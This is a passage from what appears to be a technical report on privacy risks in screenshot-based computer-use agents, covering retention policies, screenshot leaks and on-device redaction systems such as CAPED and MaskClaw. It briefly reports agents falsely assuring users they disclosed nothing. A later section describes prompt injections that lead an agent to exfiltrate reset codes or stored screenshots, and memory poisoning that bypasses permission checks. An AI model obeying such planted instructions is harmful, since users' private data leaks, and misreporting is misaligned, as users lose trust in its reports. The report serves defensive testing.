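A check can also approve one action while the computer carries out another, because a page may change between the screenshot and the click. An agent may take several seconds to choose an action, and a page can move or replace a button in far less time. Asking the user to confirm the action makes the gap longer, since the user has to read the request. Sometimes an attacker times the change, but a late-loading advert can have the same effect.

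Taking another screenshot just before the click shortens the time in which the screen can change unnoticed, but doesn't eliminate it. In a browser, the client can also check which element is now under the coordinates and whether its destination still matches the approved one. For purchases and messages, it is safest to make the final check on the outgoing request. The client holds the request, compares its contents with what the user or the earlier check approved, and sends that same request only if they match. Changes on the screen can't alter the request while the client holds it.

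## Finding out what screenshots reveal and how long copies are kept

An agent sends its provider everything in its screenshots, even if it never encounters a hostile instruction. Limiting the agent's actions doesn't prevent this, because the provider receives a bank notification captured in a screenshot whether or not the agent clicks on it. To judge the privacy risk, a team has to find out what the screenshots contain, who keeps copies and for how long.

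### Making an inventory

Incidental exposure means that a screenshot captures sensitive content the task does not need. *CAPED* (2026), which describes a privacy filter for phone agents, counts pictures and indirect clues as sensitive, along with text that identifies someone. It tests the filter on 28 tasks with sensitive details planted in advance. A team can use the same approach to inventory what its own agent's screenshots reveal. The team invents a user, fills a test device with that user's data, runs tasks that real users often request, and checks which planted details leave the device.

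The invented user needs more than a name and a card number. Cen, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *PriMobiBench*, list 25 kinds of private information, grouped into identifiers, social attributes, behaviour and preferences, health, and finances. They also list 30 places on a phone where such information appears. Five are outside any app: app icons, gallery thumbnails, notifications, the status bar and widgets. For the kettle purchase, part of an inventory might look like this:

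| In the screenshot | Did the task need it? | What it could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery address | Only at checkout | Where the user lives |
| Message preview from a clinic | No | A medical appointment |
| Faces in a photo widget | No | Family members |
| Step count in a health widget | No | Fitness or an illness |
| Recommended baby products | No | A pregnancy or a new child |
| Titles of other browser tabs | No | The user's bank or employer |

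The second column should apply to each step, not just to the whole task. An agent buying a kettle needs the delivery address at checkout, but not while it compares kettles on a page that also shows "Deliver to" and a postcode.

The team has to work from the images the client actually sent, including zoomed captures, and any text list sent with them. It should also keep failed runs, because an agent that opens the wrong app captures a screen nobody planned for. Cen and colleagues removed accidental clicks, failed actions and unexpected pop-ups from their recordings to make the runs comparable, but they note that such errors may expose more in real use.

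The inventory should record how many times each item left the device. The agents in *SEAM* receive only the current screenshot and the two before it, so the client sends 57 images during a 20-screenshot task instead of the 210 in the earlier example. A notification in the third screenshot leaves the device three times instead of 18. But the agents keep the full text of their earlier replies, so if a reply mentions the clinic's message, the client keeps sending that text at every later step, even after it stops sending the screenshot.

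Two people should separately list what the screenshots contain and then compare lists, because each will overlook something. They should then give a vision-language model all the screenshots from the run and ask what it can infer about the user. For example, a calendar entry for a cancelled jog, a message from a physiotherapist and a search for knee supports together suggest an injury that no single screenshot shows. As a control, the team should ask the same questions without the screenshots, because a model choosing between two genders will be right about half the time by guessing.

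### What models learned from phone screenshots

Cen and colleagues measured how much the provider, or anyone else who obtains stored copies, could learn from an agent's screenshots. They assumed the observer only looks at the screenshots and never interferes with the agent.

The researchers invented 50 users and gave each a value for all 25 kinds of information. An agent then carried out assigned tasks in 16 Android apps, such as adding a product to an Amazon basket or creating a calendar event. The dataset has 320 runs, with an average of 11.4 screenshots each, and 2,960 planted details, about nine per run. They entered roughly two-thirds of these details through the apps or the phone's settings and used an image generator to add the rest to finished screenshots.

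Five models received the screenshots in order, listed the private information on each screen, and then filled in a profile of the user. GPT-5-mini checked the answers against the correct values, and its grades matched those of human judges in 98.5% of 400 checked cases. The last two columns show the profile results separately for details stated on screen and details the model had to infer.

| Model | Planted details recognised | Profile entries correct | Stated details | Inferred details |
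|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 43.8% | 40.1% | 58.9% | 25.9% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 65.2% | 47.6% | 62.1% | 36.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 75.4% | 56.2% | 81.7% | 37.0% |
| GLM-4.5V | 70.7% | 60.3% | 76.2% | 48.3% |
| GPT-5-mini | 82.5% | 69.5% | 83.3% | 59.1% |

The study's text gives 74.7% for GPT-5-mini in the first column, but its abstract and one of its tables give 82.5%. The higher figure fits the other results better, since GPT-5-mini recognised 82.9% of the details entered through apps and 81.7% of those drawn in afterwards, which gives a weighted average of 82.5%.

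GPT-5-mini got names, genders, phone numbers and email addresses right in 87–93% of cases, and bank cards and income levels in 82–88%. Most models scored below 50% on habits and preferences. Models read information well in profile pages, contact lists and labelled app icons, but less well in status bars, gallery thumbnails, adverts and profile pictures. A defender shouldn't rely on that weakness, because the gap between small and large models was widest on these harder items.

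The profile's accuracy also depends on how much effort goes into building it. GPT-5-mini got 41.7% of the profile right when simply asked to describe the user, and 71.2% when it revised the profile over several rounds. These rates measure what a determined reader could learn from the screenshots and are not evidence that providers build such profiles.

New screenshots add to the risk from old ones because they can be used to update a user's profile. Cen and colleagues gave each of the 50 users four tasks, one after another, and changed about three habits or preferences between tasks. Using only the screenshots from each task, GPT-5-mini recovered 71.4% of the current profile and 68.3% of the changed entries.

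In a related experiment, Cen and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-VL-7B about the same run five times, with its earlier answers still in the conversation, and the share of correct entries rose from 33.7% to 52.3%. The model saw no new screenshots, so the gain came from repeated questioning and is weak evidence of what an agent reveals over months of use. The researchers also report that profiles became more complete as they added screenshots from other apps, but they give no rates.

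The percentages may be too high because some correct answers could be lucky guesses. The study reports no rate for guessing without screenshots and does not count wrong entries. Income, for example, had only four possible values. The rates for inferred details are probably too low, because the first prompt told the models to report only what was explicitly visible and not to infer anything. Planting details in the screenshots seems to have made little difference. On unaltered, hand-labelled screenshots, GPT-5-mini recognised 81.2% of private details and got 72.4% of the profile right. On iPhone screenshots, the rates were 78.6% and 65.2%.

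In a small user study, 16 people viewed screenshots from two invented users' tasks and rated the risk of each kind of information leaking. The models had correctly inferred the information in 32% of the cases that participants rated as low or uncertain risk. People mostly missed interests and occupations, which no screen stated outright. A team that relies only on human reviewers will probably miss the same kinds of information.

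### What masking removed

Cen and colleagues also tested whether hiding private content would help. A local model with 8 billion parameters divided each screenshot into buttons, text and images, then judged whether each element was sensitive and whether the task needed it. The program pixelated some elements before sending the screenshot. The table gives relative reductions, with the range across the five models that built profiles and the four agents that carried out tasks.

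| What the program hid | Fall in correct profile entries | Fall in correct agent actions |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitive areas, without identifying separate elements | 17–26% | 27–34% |
| Every sensitive element | 35–58% | 15–20% |
| Only sensitive elements the task didn't need | 31–47% | 6–10% |

The study's abstract reports a 58% fall in profiling alongside a performance loss of about 8%, but no single setting achieved both. The fall in profiling came from hiding every sensitive element, and the 8% loss came from hiding only the unneeded ones. When only the unneeded ones were hidden, GPT-5-mini still got 47.2% of profile entries right, compared with 69.5% without masking.

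A fall of 6–10% in correct actions can also have a larger effect on a whole task. The agent AutoGLM-Phone's share of correct actions fell from 94.3% to 88.4%. If errors were independent, its chance of getting 11 actions right in a row would fall from 52% to 26%. The real loss is probably smaller because agents can often recover from a wrong click. The researchers did not measure completed tasks, only whether single actions matched recorded answers.

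Deciding which private information a task needs is difficult. Cen and colleagues classify 24.8% of the private information as unneeded and 19.7% as needed, which leaves more than half in neither category. An inventory should have an "unclear" category for such items, and someone who knows the task should review it. The local model also took 19.7 seconds per screenshot on a powerful graphics card, which is too slow for most interactive tasks.

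Masking reassured people more than it hindered the models. The number of viewers who rated the overall risk as high fell from 13 of 16 to 5, a drop of 62%, while GPT-5-mini's profile became only 32% less accurate. So a masked screenshot that looks safe to a reviewer still needs to be tested with a model.

### Where copies remain

The planted details make copies easier to find. After a run, the team can search the device, the server logs and the backups for the invented clinic's name, using OCR for images. It should repeat the search after deleting the task.

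The first copy may be a file on the user's own device. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, another app could alter screenshots kept in shared storage. Such storage is also unsuitable for keeping screenshots private, and the researchers recommend keeping them in memory only. According to OpenAI's *Data retention in the ChatGPT macOS app*, taking a screenshot in ChatGPT Classic creates a temporary file on the Mac. The upload can start before the user sends the message, so a user who notices a bank balance in the screenshot and cancels may already have uploaded it.

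The agent's text history can contain the same information as its screenshots. *AgentTell* (2026) notes that Browser Use saves a record of every session, which includes the model's output, the page's address and the result of each action for every step. If the model wrote "the clinic has moved the appointment to Tuesday", that sentence remains in the record after the screenshots are deleted.

Some agents also keep memories between tasks. In *AfterDeleteBench* (2026), agents could often still reveal information after the source record was deleted. Even when the complete text was no longer in memory, they reassembled it from parts stored separately. *FORGETMENOT* (2026) describes a test for commercial agents in which the tester looks at the visible list of memories, asks what the agent remembers about the user, and then asks about individual attributes such as an address. A correct answer after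 deletion shows that a copy survived. A denial is weaker evidence that the information is gone, because the agent may still reveal it when asked a different question.

The provider's employees may see screenshots. *ChatGPT agent*, OpenAI's help page for a product it has since withdrawn, lists four reasons authorised staff and contractors could view them: investigating abuse or a security incident, answering a support request, handling legal matters, and improving models unless the user had opted out. OpenAI logged this access. The inventory should therefore list the provider's staff and contractors as possible viewers, even if the team's own logs contain no screenshots.

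### Retention, deletion and training

How long a provider keeps a screenshot depends on the product as much as on the company. OpenAI's published rules show how much they can differ:

| OpenAI service | How long data stays | After the user deletes it |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT agent, now withdrawn | Until the user deletes the chat | Up to 90 days |
| Ordinary ChatGPT chats | Until the user deletes them or a workspace rule removes them | Up to 30 days, with exceptions |
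| API | 30 days by default, or no retention by agreement | Automatic deletion |

The first row comes from the *ChatGPT agent* page and the second from OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*. *API Data Retention and 30-Day Deletion*, from ConductAtlas' third-party record of company policies, lists a 30-day retention period for the API and an option for customers to request no retention. Cen and colleagues say that providers may keep some stored application states and conversations for longer. This matters to developers whose client relies on OpenAI to store earlier turns.

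OpenAI's current replacement for ChatGPT agent is a browser that runs on the company's servers. OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* refers users to their general data settings and gives no retention period for screenshots. DataNorth's *ChatGPT Data Privacy*, a vendor's guide, gives a retention period of 90 days after deletion. That would match the period for ChatGPT agent, but a company with a legal duty to delete data should get the period from OpenAI in writing.

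OpenAI introduced the longer retention period for Operator, the predecessor of ChatGPT agent, and said it needed the extra 60 days to combat misuse, according to *OpenAI's Operator May Store Deleted Data for Up to 90 Days*. Agent screenshots often contain more information than ordinary chats, yet they stayed on OpenAI's servers three times as long after deletion.

Companies may keep data longer than their stated retention period. OpenAI's rules allow it to keep deleted data longer for legal or security reasons, and OpenAI told its users that a court order overrode normal deletion during its lawsuit with the New York Times.

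Training follows separate rules. OpenAI did not train on business customers' agent data by default. For individual subscribers, the *ChatGPT agent* page is ambiguous about the default. One passage says the company uses screenshots to improve its models if the user has opted in, and another says it does so unless the user has opted out. Users should therefore check the setting instead of assuming a default. The page also explains how to switch it off. Doing so affects new conversations, while older ones have to be deleted separately.

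Since June 2026, Anthropic has required businesses that use Claude Fable 5 to let it keep their conversations for 30 days. It later announced an alternative that would let companies with zero-retention agreements store the data on their own servers or with certain cloud providers. At about the same time, OpenAI previewed Private Safety Processing, a system for eligible API and enterprise customers. Abdullahi notes in *OpenAI Challenges Anthropic's Data Retention Approach With a Privacy-Focused Alternative* that OpenAI's zero-retention terms don't cover consumer subscriptions. The terms also let OpenAI keep images for manual review if its systems flag them as possible child sexual abuse material. A filter can flag a harmless family photo by mistake, so OpenAI may keep some of the images an agent sends even under zero retention.

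Both companies have a reason to keep some history. CX Today's *OpenAI Wants Enterprises to Trust Its Frontier Models With Sensitive Customer Data* reports that OpenAI argues some misuse becomes visible only across several sessions, as when someone repeatedly probes a safeguard or an agent exceeds its authority.

Some product features keep sensitive content out of screenshots, so it doesn't need a retention rule. ChatGPT agent took no screenshots while a user had control of its browser. The cloud browser has a separate sign-in form that sends the password directly to the remote browser without showing it to the model. The user stays logged in for later tasks until the session expires, so screenshots can still show pages that require the login. Users can end these sessions by clearing the browser's cookies.

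Before approving any provider, a team should find out how long the provider keeps screenshots, how long deletion takes, whether the provider trains on them by default, and who can access them. The team should check these rules for the exact product and subscription it will use, and record the date it checked, because companies revise them often.

### Recall, a stored history of the screen

Microsoft's Recall takes regular screenshots of a Windows PC so the user can search past activity. It isn't a computer-use agent, but its history since 2024 shows what can go wrong when a program stores pictures of everything on a screen.

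Microsoft announced Recall in May 2024. According to Voss's personal blog, the first design was on by default and stored most of its data unencrypted. The security researcher Alexander Hagenah then published TotalRecall, a tool that extracted Recall's history, and Microsoft withdrew the feature in June before its planned launch. Microsoft released a redesigned preview in November 2024 and made Recall generally available in April 2025.

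The new version of Recall is off until the user turns it on. It encrypts its history, decrypts it inside a protected area of memory and requires Windows Hello, Microsoft's system for signing in with a face, fingerprint or PIN. Microsoft's *Update on Recall security and privacy architecture* (2024) adds that users can exclude apps and websites, set how long Recall keeps its content, delete that content and pause Recall. A filter for passwords, national ID numbers and payment cards is on by default.

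Journalists soon tested Recall's filter. Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft Recall screenshots credit cards and Social Security numbers* reports that the filter worked on the payment pages of two online shops, but Recall captured card details typed into another form. The Register's *Tested* (2025) again found many failures. It's FOSS summarises that Recall skipped Chrome's password manager and files containing the words "username" or "password", but captured a plain list of credentials without those words. Recall also blocked bank account numbers but saved account balances. PC Gamer's *New report alleges Microsoft Recall is still screenshotting credit card numbers* also reports that the filter usually worked when keywords indicating sensitive information were on the screen.

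These cases were hand-picked, so they don't give an overall error rate. They do suggest that an inventory should include the same planted secret with and without a label, in a web form, a document and a chat. Excluding a website needs a separate test. Microsoft's *Privacy and control over your Recall experience* warns that parts of a filtered site can still appear in screenshots, for example as embedded content, in the browser's history or in the title of a background tab.

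In March 2026, Hagenah reported a different weakness to Microsoft. He considered the encrypted database sound but not the way Windows delivers its contents, according to Tech Newsday's *Microsoft's Recall feature raises new security concerns despite overhaul*. Another Windows process receives the decrypted pictures to display them, and TechSpot explains that his new tool, TotalRecall Reloaded, obtains them from that process without administrator rights.

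iTnews' *Microsoft says new Windows Recall bypass isn't a vulnerability* reports Microsoft's position that the bypass tool works within Recall's documented security design, since it needs local access as the logged-in user. Microsoft is right that a program with the user's full rights can already do a great deal of harm, but a screen history also lets it read things the user saw earlier and didn't keep, such as a message deleted weeks ago. Encrypting an agent's stored screenshots protects them if the disk is stolen, but it may do nothing against software running in the user's own session.

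### When stored screenshots leak

Screenshots can leak from where they are stored, without an attack on the computer that took them. WorkComposer, a program that employers use to monitor staff, takes screenshots of employees' computers at intervals. In February 2025, researchers at the news site Cybernews found more than 21 million of these screenshots in an Amazon storage folder that anyone on the internet could open. Cluley (2025) reports in *21 million employee screenshots leaked in bossware breach blunder* that the folder had no encryption or password and also contained usernames, IP addresses and device details. The screenshots could show emails, internal chats, confidential documents and login details, according to the Cybernews report quoted in Slashdot's *Employee Monitoring App Leaks 21 Million Screenshots In Real Time*.

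According to the technology blog BornCity, the researchers found the folder on 20 February and told the company the next day, but the folder remained open until 1 April, 40 days after the discovery. During that time, the company's customers had no protection, however secure their own computers were, though the open folder doesn't prove that anyone else copied the pictures.

WorkComposer claims more than 200,000 users, so the screenshots would average about 105 per user. An agent that takes 20 screenshots per task reaches that number during its sixth task.

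Another monitoring program, WebWork, exposed over 13 million logs and screenshots in an open Amazon folder, according to BornCity. Ars Technica's *Reverse-lookup service exposed millions of photos of people's faces* (August 2026) described more than 9 million image files, apparently including screenshots, that the people-search site ClarityCheck had left open. The folder's address was in the website's public code. None of these companies ran computer-use agents, but an agent vendor that stores screenshots in the cloud can make the same error. A simple test is to request a stored picture by its address from a computer that isn't logged in and confirm that the server refuses.

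### Deleting screenshots or keeping them as evidence

Deleting every screenshot immediately would prevent such leaks, but it would also remove the best evidence of a visual injection. Suppose the agent buys the wrong kettle and the shop later replaces the seller's photo. A log of clicks shows what the agent did, but only the screenshot can show whether the page contained faint text or an altered picture. Shah and Kathrotia point out in *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) that a client can often rerun a command to recover its output, but can't capture a past screen again.

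Investigators also need screenshots to establish what the agent sent. *SCOUT* (2026), a system that checks an agent's work after a task, retrieves archived screenshots to find evidence such as a submitted form that disappeared when the agent moved to another page.

*Separating Disclosure from Authorization* (2026) describes how audit logs collect the data that customers most need to protect. To make tampering visible, each entry in such a log includes a hash of the previous entry, which is a short fingerprint that changes if the entry changes. Deleting an entry therefore breaks the chain of hashes. Companies often keep these logs for years. *Auditable Agents* (2026) acknowledges that full records can conflict with data-protection rules such as the EU's GDPR, but does not propose a way to reconcile them.

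Shah and Kathrotia suggest several compromises, each of which loses something different:

| What the team keeps | What it still shows | What it loses or leaves exposed |
|---|---|---|
| A hash of each screenshot | Whether a surviving picture is the original | Everything on the screen, if no picture survives |
| The area around each click | What the agent clicked | An instruction elsewhere on the page |
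| The first screenshot and later changes | The complete sequence | Nothing is lost, but private content remains |
| Redacted screenshots | The layout and most of the page | Evidence in the redacted areas |
| Full screenshots with restricted access | Everything the model received | All private content, if the store leaks |

Shah and Kathrotia estimate that a thousand screenshots take up hundreds of megabytes to gigabytes of disk space. Storing only the changes between screenshots reduces this but doesn't protect privacy. Cropping protects privacy better, but it can remove evidence of the attacks this report covers, because the words that misled the agent may be far from the button it clicked.

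The team can delete screenshots without breaking the permanent log if it stores hashes and pictures separately. The log then contains only each screenshot's hash and a reference to the file, while the picture is kept in an encrypted store with its own deletion date. Deleting the picture leaves the chain of hashes intact. For a redacted copy, the log needs hashes of both the original and the redacted version, because redaction changes the hash.

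Text records can answer many questions without stored screenshots. Shah and Kathrotia built a logger that records where content came from and how it moved into the model's input, memory and actions. In 120 runs with planted faults, these records led to the step that caused the fault 98.3% of the time, compared with 16.7% for a log of tool calls alone. The researchers had designed the records to expose the kinds of fault they planted, and none of these was specifically visual. If an image with optimised pixels caused a fault, an investigator could see from the records that a screenshot had arrived but could not examine the image.

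For most teams, the sensible compromise is to keep all screenshots briefly and a few for longer. Suppose 100 agents each carry out ten tasks a day with 20 screenshots per task. They produce 20,000 pictures a day, or 1.8 million in 90 days. If the team deletes ordinary tasks after seven days and keeps only the 1% of tasks that raised an alarm for the full 90, it stores

7 × 20,000 + 83 × 200 = 156,600 pictures

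This is 91% fewer. Besides detector alarms, reasons to keep a task could include a payment, an upload, a message to a new recipient or a user complaint.

Under this policy, if nobody notices an attack within seven days, the screenshots of it will already have been deleted. Seven days is only an example, and a team whose customers usually report wrong orders after their monthly bank statement arrives would need to keep screenshots for about five weeks. The team can limit the extra exposure by requiring two people to approve access to the older screenshots and logging each time someone opens one.

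### When the agent sends the archive

The two risks in this report combine when an attacker uses a planted instruction to get at stored screenshots. Redaction and short retention then also limit the harm from injection, because they leave less for a misled agent to find.

In an example on OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent* page, a user asks the agent to find a restaurant for a group dinner by checking a calendar and recent emails. While researching, the agent reads a malicious comment containing instructions to fetch a password reset code from Gmail and send it to another website. The example doesn't involve screenshots, but if the agent can open the folder with its own earlier screenshots, an attacker could use such a comment to request those instead, without knowing what they contain. At ten tasks a day and 20 screenshots per task, one agent's folder would hold 18,000 screenshots after 90 days.

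An attacker can steal stored screenshots through the agent if the agent follows the attacker's instruction, can read the archive, and can send files or text somewhere the attacker can see. Training makes the agent less likely to follow the instruction but doesn't eliminate the risk. A developer can remove the agent's access to the archive entirely, because the agent has no need to read it. The client should save the screenshots under a separate account that the agent's programs cannot use, on another machine if possible. As the criticism of Recall shows, encryption alone would not be enough, because an agent that works in the user's session has the user's rights.

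An agent may be able to reach past screenshots through its browser as well as through the folder on the computer. If a provider's chat history includes them and the browser is logged in to that account, the agent may be able to open the history like any other web page. The same is true of a monitoring dashboard or a shared drive with debugging logs. Using a separate browser profile that isn't logged in to any of these accounts prevents this.

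An agent's memory can delay an attack and make it harder to trace. Shah and Kathrotia cite an experiment in which a web agent read one manipulated product page, saved the planted instructions to its memory and later recalled them on other websites, where they bypassed permission checks. An investigator with only the screenshots from the day of the leak would not find the page that caused it. The log therefore has to record which page each memory came from, and the team has to keep that page's screenshot for as long as the memory exists.

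To test this path, a team can place a picture showing a unique invented account number in the archive, along with a text record containing a second number. The team then sets up a dummy server to receive uploads and gives the agent an ordinary task on a page that includes a harmless test instruction to share an old file. The team should record attempts to open the archive as well as completed uploads. The server's log is better evidence of uploads than the agent's own report. *AgentTell* takes its leak scores from a test site's access log and separately counts the sessions in which an agent assured the user it had disclosed nothing.

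## Redacting screenshots before they leave the device

Redaction means removing or replacing sensitive content in a screenshot before the client sends or stores it. A provider can't store or leak content it never receives. However, the agent still has to work from the redacted screenshot. Blacking out a whole chat list, for example, protects everyone in it, but it also prevents the agent from finding Bob when the user wants to send him a photo.

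### One screen, step by step

In the example task in *CAPED*, the user asks the agent to send Bob a beach photo. The agent opens a messaging app, and the client takes a screenshot of the chat list. The client finds the text with OCR, and a second program draws boxes around pictures and icons. Anything both programs miss goes to the provider unchanged.

The client then identifies which items are sensitive. Text with a fixed format, such as a phone number or an email address, is the easiest to identify because a search pattern can match it. Names require a program that recognises them from context. Pictures have no format to match, so the client has to examine each one or treat all pictures on certain screens as private.

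Next, the client judges whether the task needs each sensitive item, and masks or replaces it accordingly. For the chat list, the result might be:

| On the screen | Sensitive? | Needed? | What the provider receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Bob" | Yes | Yes | NAME#1 |
| Bob's profile picture | Yes | No, the name is enough | A grey box |
| "Clinic: your results are ready" | Yes | No | A grey box |
| Anna's name and a photo of Anna's child | Yes | No | Grey boxes |
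| Search button | No | Perhaps | The original pixels |

The client replaces "Bob" with the placeholder NAME#1 in the screenshot and keeps a table on the device that links the two. If the agent clicks the row that contains NAME#1, the client can pass the click through unchanged, because the redacted picture has the same layout as the real screen. If the agent types NAME#1 into the search box, the client types "Bob" instead, and then has to redact the name from the search box in the next screenshot. It also has to make the same replacement in any text list or web address that it sends with the picture.

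Restoring the real values behind placeholders gives attackers a new way to steal them. If a planted instruction gets the agent to type ADDR#1 into a message to the kettle's seller, the client will fill in the real address, even though the model never saw it. *PrivacyGuard* (Yuan and Li, 2026) describes a system that restores placeholders in this way but leaves the agent's other software to control where a value may go. A developer should therefore tie each placeholder to permitted destinations, so that the client restores a delivery address only in the shop's checkout form.

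### Why the decision has to be local

A developer could send the screenshot to a large cloud model and ask which parts to hide, but the provider would then have the unredacted picture. Zhao, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *MaskClaw*, call this the "cloud-dependency paradox". They allow the decision about what to hide to be made on the phone or laptop itself, a workstation, or a company's own server, as long as the user or the organisation controls the machine.

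The user's instruction also needs redaction. "Send Bob the photo of my biopsy report" reveals a name, a relationship and a medical problem before the agent opens any app. *CAPED* therefore uses a small language model on the trusted side to read the instruction and determine what the task needs.

Redaction also has to replace a name with the same placeholder in the instruction and on the screen. If the instruction contains "Bob" but the screen shows NAME#1, the agent looks for "Bob" and can't find it. *Anonymization-Enhanced Privacy Protection for Mobile GUI Agents* (Zhao, Zou and colleagues, 2026) describes this failure with a contact called Alice. The agent also fails if Alice has one placeholder in the instruction and another on the screen, so the paper's system uses one table of placeholders for the whole session.

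Another rule covers names that the detector recognises on a screen but not in the instruction. If the detector does not flag a word in the instruction, that word stays visible for the rest of the session. This keeps the instruction and the screen consistent, but a name missed in the instruction stays exposed on every later screen that shows it.

Deciding locally what to redact usually means using a smaller model, and even large models are poor at finding private content. *GUIGuard-Bench* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well eight vision-language models could find the regions that people had marked as private in 4,080 screenshots from 241 agent tasks on Android phones and PCs.

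| What the model had to do | Android | PC |
|---|---|---|
| Say whether the screenshot contained anything private | 89.0% | 63.3% |
| Find a private item, with the right text and position | 52.9% | 13.5% |
| Also label its risk, category and necessity correctly | 8.8% | 0.6% |

The second row matters most for redaction, because a client can mask an item without knowing its exact category. The position requirement was fairly strict, since the overlap between the model's box and the human one had to cover at least 60% of their combined area. OCR gives more reliable positions for text, which is one reason the systems in this section don't rely on a vision-language model to draw the boxes. The PC results are still concerning because most of the redaction systems described here were built for phones, and desktop screens hold far more text.

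### CAPED, which shows what the task needs

*CAPED*, published in June 2026, decides separately for each element on each screen. Like Cen and colleagues' masking program, it considers both how private an element is and whether the task needs it. Its rule is

exposure(e | s, τ) = resolve(C(s), T(τ), M(e), V(e, τ))

where e is the element, s the screen and τ the task. C is the privacy level of the screen, T is what the task needs, M is whether the element is text or a picture, and V is any evidence that this particular element matches the task. "Resolve" is a fixed table that takes these inputs and tells the client to show the element, mask it or check it further. A reviewer can read the table, which is an advantage over asking a model for a verdict each time.

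The privacy level comes mainly from the name of the open app:

| Level | Shown by default | Typical screens |
|---|---|---|
| Public | Text and pictures | Settings, tools, games |
| Privacy | Text only | Gallery, maps, files, finance |
| Text-privacy | Neither | Messages, contacts, social feeds, health |

T is a short list of entries, each with an app, a subject and a type. For Bob's photo, the entries might be (Messages, Bob, person) and (Gallery, beach photo, item). The chat list is at the strictest level, so everything on it starts masked. Bob's name matches the first entry, so the client shows it as a placeholder, while Anna's row stays hidden. In the gallery, a local vision model checks whether each thumbnail shows a beach. An entry for one app doesn't unlock similar content in another.

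This check works best for things a model can recognise by looking. It is less reliable for "the beach photo from last weekend", because the date may not be visible in the picture. For requests with no named target, such as finding the latest receipt, *CAPED* has an "open" type that allows relevant content throughout the matching app. These requests caused much of the leakage that remained in its tests.

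The default for unfamiliar apps is a more serious gap. If no rule covers a screen, *CAPED* treats it as public and sends everything, because many such screens are menus or settings. But a small clinic's appointment app would also be unfamiliar. A smaller concern is that finance screens show text by default, so an account balance would probably stay visible unless the later placeholder step recognised it. For a work phone with a fixed set of apps, a developer could write rules for all of them and block everything else. *CAPED* has not been tested with this stricter default, so it is unknown how many more tasks would fail.

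### What CAPED's tests measured

In the 28 tasks with planted details, the researchers gave each private fact a weight from 1 for a shopping preference to 3 for health, money or legal matters. GPT-5.4 read all the screenshots from a run and listed the facts it could find evidence for. The leakage score is

leakage = weight of the leaked facts / weight of all planted facts the task didn't need

If a screen held a medical message (3), a private chat (2) and a shopping preference (1), and only the chat was readable, the score would be 2/6, or 0.33.

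| Version | Tasks completed | Leakage in completed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | 24 of 28 | 0.766 |
| Placeholders for text only | 24 of 28 | 0.752 |
| *CAPED* without checks on single elements | 21 of 28 | 0.124 |
| *CAPED* without knowledge of the task | 9 of 28 | 0.028 |
| Full *CAPED* | 25 of 28 | 0.268 |

Measuring privacy only on completed tasks keeps a system from seeming private just because it fails early. When *CAPED* ran without knowledge of the task, it hid so much that 10 of its 19 incomplete runs ended before the agent reached the private screens. Replacing names and similar text barely helped, because thumbnails, recommendations and health displays stayed visible.

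The reduction in leakage varied widely between apps. Leakage fell from 1.000 to 0.217 in mock apps built for the test and from 0.847 to 0.254 in simple local apps. In Gmail, Google Drive and Google Photos, it fell only from 0.433 to 0.347. The two Google figures each come from just seven or eight completed runs, but they are the closest to ordinary use, and they suggest a much smaller benefit than the overall average.

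To measure how redaction affects everyday tasks, the researchers ran the small agent model GUI-Owl-7B on AndroidWorld, a public set of 116 phone tasks. It completed 77 tasks without protection and 64 with *CAPED*. With *CAPED*, it failed 19 tasks that it had completed without protection and completed 6 that it had failed without protection. If redaction made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur about 1.5% of the time, so the drop in completed tasks is probably real.

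The researchers attributed six of the 19 failures mainly to faults in the test environment or apps, and another six were recoverable in diagnostic reruns. In the other seven, *CAPED* affected what the agent did. In most of these, the altered screenshot led the agent to take a different path, or the agent ran out of steps. *CAPED* rarely hid a button the agent needed. A stronger agent might recover more often, but nobody has tested *CAPED* with one.

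The AndroidWorld run also included many unfamiliar screens, which *CAPED* sent without masking. The 64 completed tasks therefore don't show how an agent would perform if every private screen were protected.

### Letting the client ask

*CAPED* normally decides without the user, while *MaskClaw*, from May 2026, can also ask them. For each screenshot, it chooses "allow", "mask" or "ask", using rules stored on the trusted side. Each rule covers a particular app, user role, recipient and action, and specifies the on-screen evidence that triggers it. For example, an account number might be fine on an expense form going to the user's employer but need masking when the recipient is a stranger.

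If several responses seem to apply, asking takes priority over masking, and masking takes priority over allowing. Two contacts called Bob in the chat list would be a good reason to ask, since a wrong guess would send a private photo to the wrong person.

Zhao, Zheng and colleagues tested these choices on 832 reconstructed screens. The correct answer was "mask" for 438, "allow" for 314 and "ask" for 80.

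| Method | Correct decisions | Cases needing a mask that got none | Cases needing a question that got one |
|---|---|---|---|
| *MaskClaw* | 71.7% | 19.6% | 37.7% |
| Fixed search patterns | 55.7% | 28.3% | 0% |
| Cloud model with full context | 16.6% | 95.6% | 97.1% |

The search patterns did hardly better than masking every screen, which would have been correct in 52.6% of cases. *MaskClaw* did clearly better but still missed most of the cases where it should have asked. In a separate analysis of its 239 errors, it allowed protected content in 95.

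The cloud model behaved better than its score suggests. It chose to ask in 754 of the 832 cases, so it rarely exposed anything through its answers. However, it had already received every raw screenshot by then. It also had no access to *MaskClaw*'s rules. The local model without those rules scored 53.3%, which suggests much of *MaskClaw*'s advantage came from the rules.

Deciding to mask a screenshot doesn't guarantee that the redaction will be good. Of 558 screenshots with visible private data, 409 passed an automatic check of the redaction, and in nearly all the others the redaction may have missed an item. A more aggressive version masked more screenshots, but only 338 passed, because it also covered too much.

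*MaskClaw* can also turn a user's corrections into new rules. In five designed scenarios, this reduced unsafe actions from 76% to 2.5% on average. But a stricter check rejected most of the candidate rules in four of the five scenarios, often because they put steps in an unsafe order. A user who approves requests out of habit could also teach the system to stop asking, so developers using this approach should have someone review new rules. Zhao, Zheng and colleagues did not measure the delay for a complete task or whether an agent could finish one.

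### Placeholders that keep their links

Masks are enough for content the task doesn't need. When the agent must use a private value, a placeholder lets it refer to the value without seeing it. Zhao, Zou and colleagues built a system that does this, which Yuan and Li call AbI ("Available but Invisible") and which PrivacyGuard later improved on. AbI replaces a phone number with a label such as PHONE_NUMBER#a1b2c, where the first part gives the type of value and the code distinguishes it from other phone numbers. When the agent enters the label, a program on the user's side replaces it with the real number.

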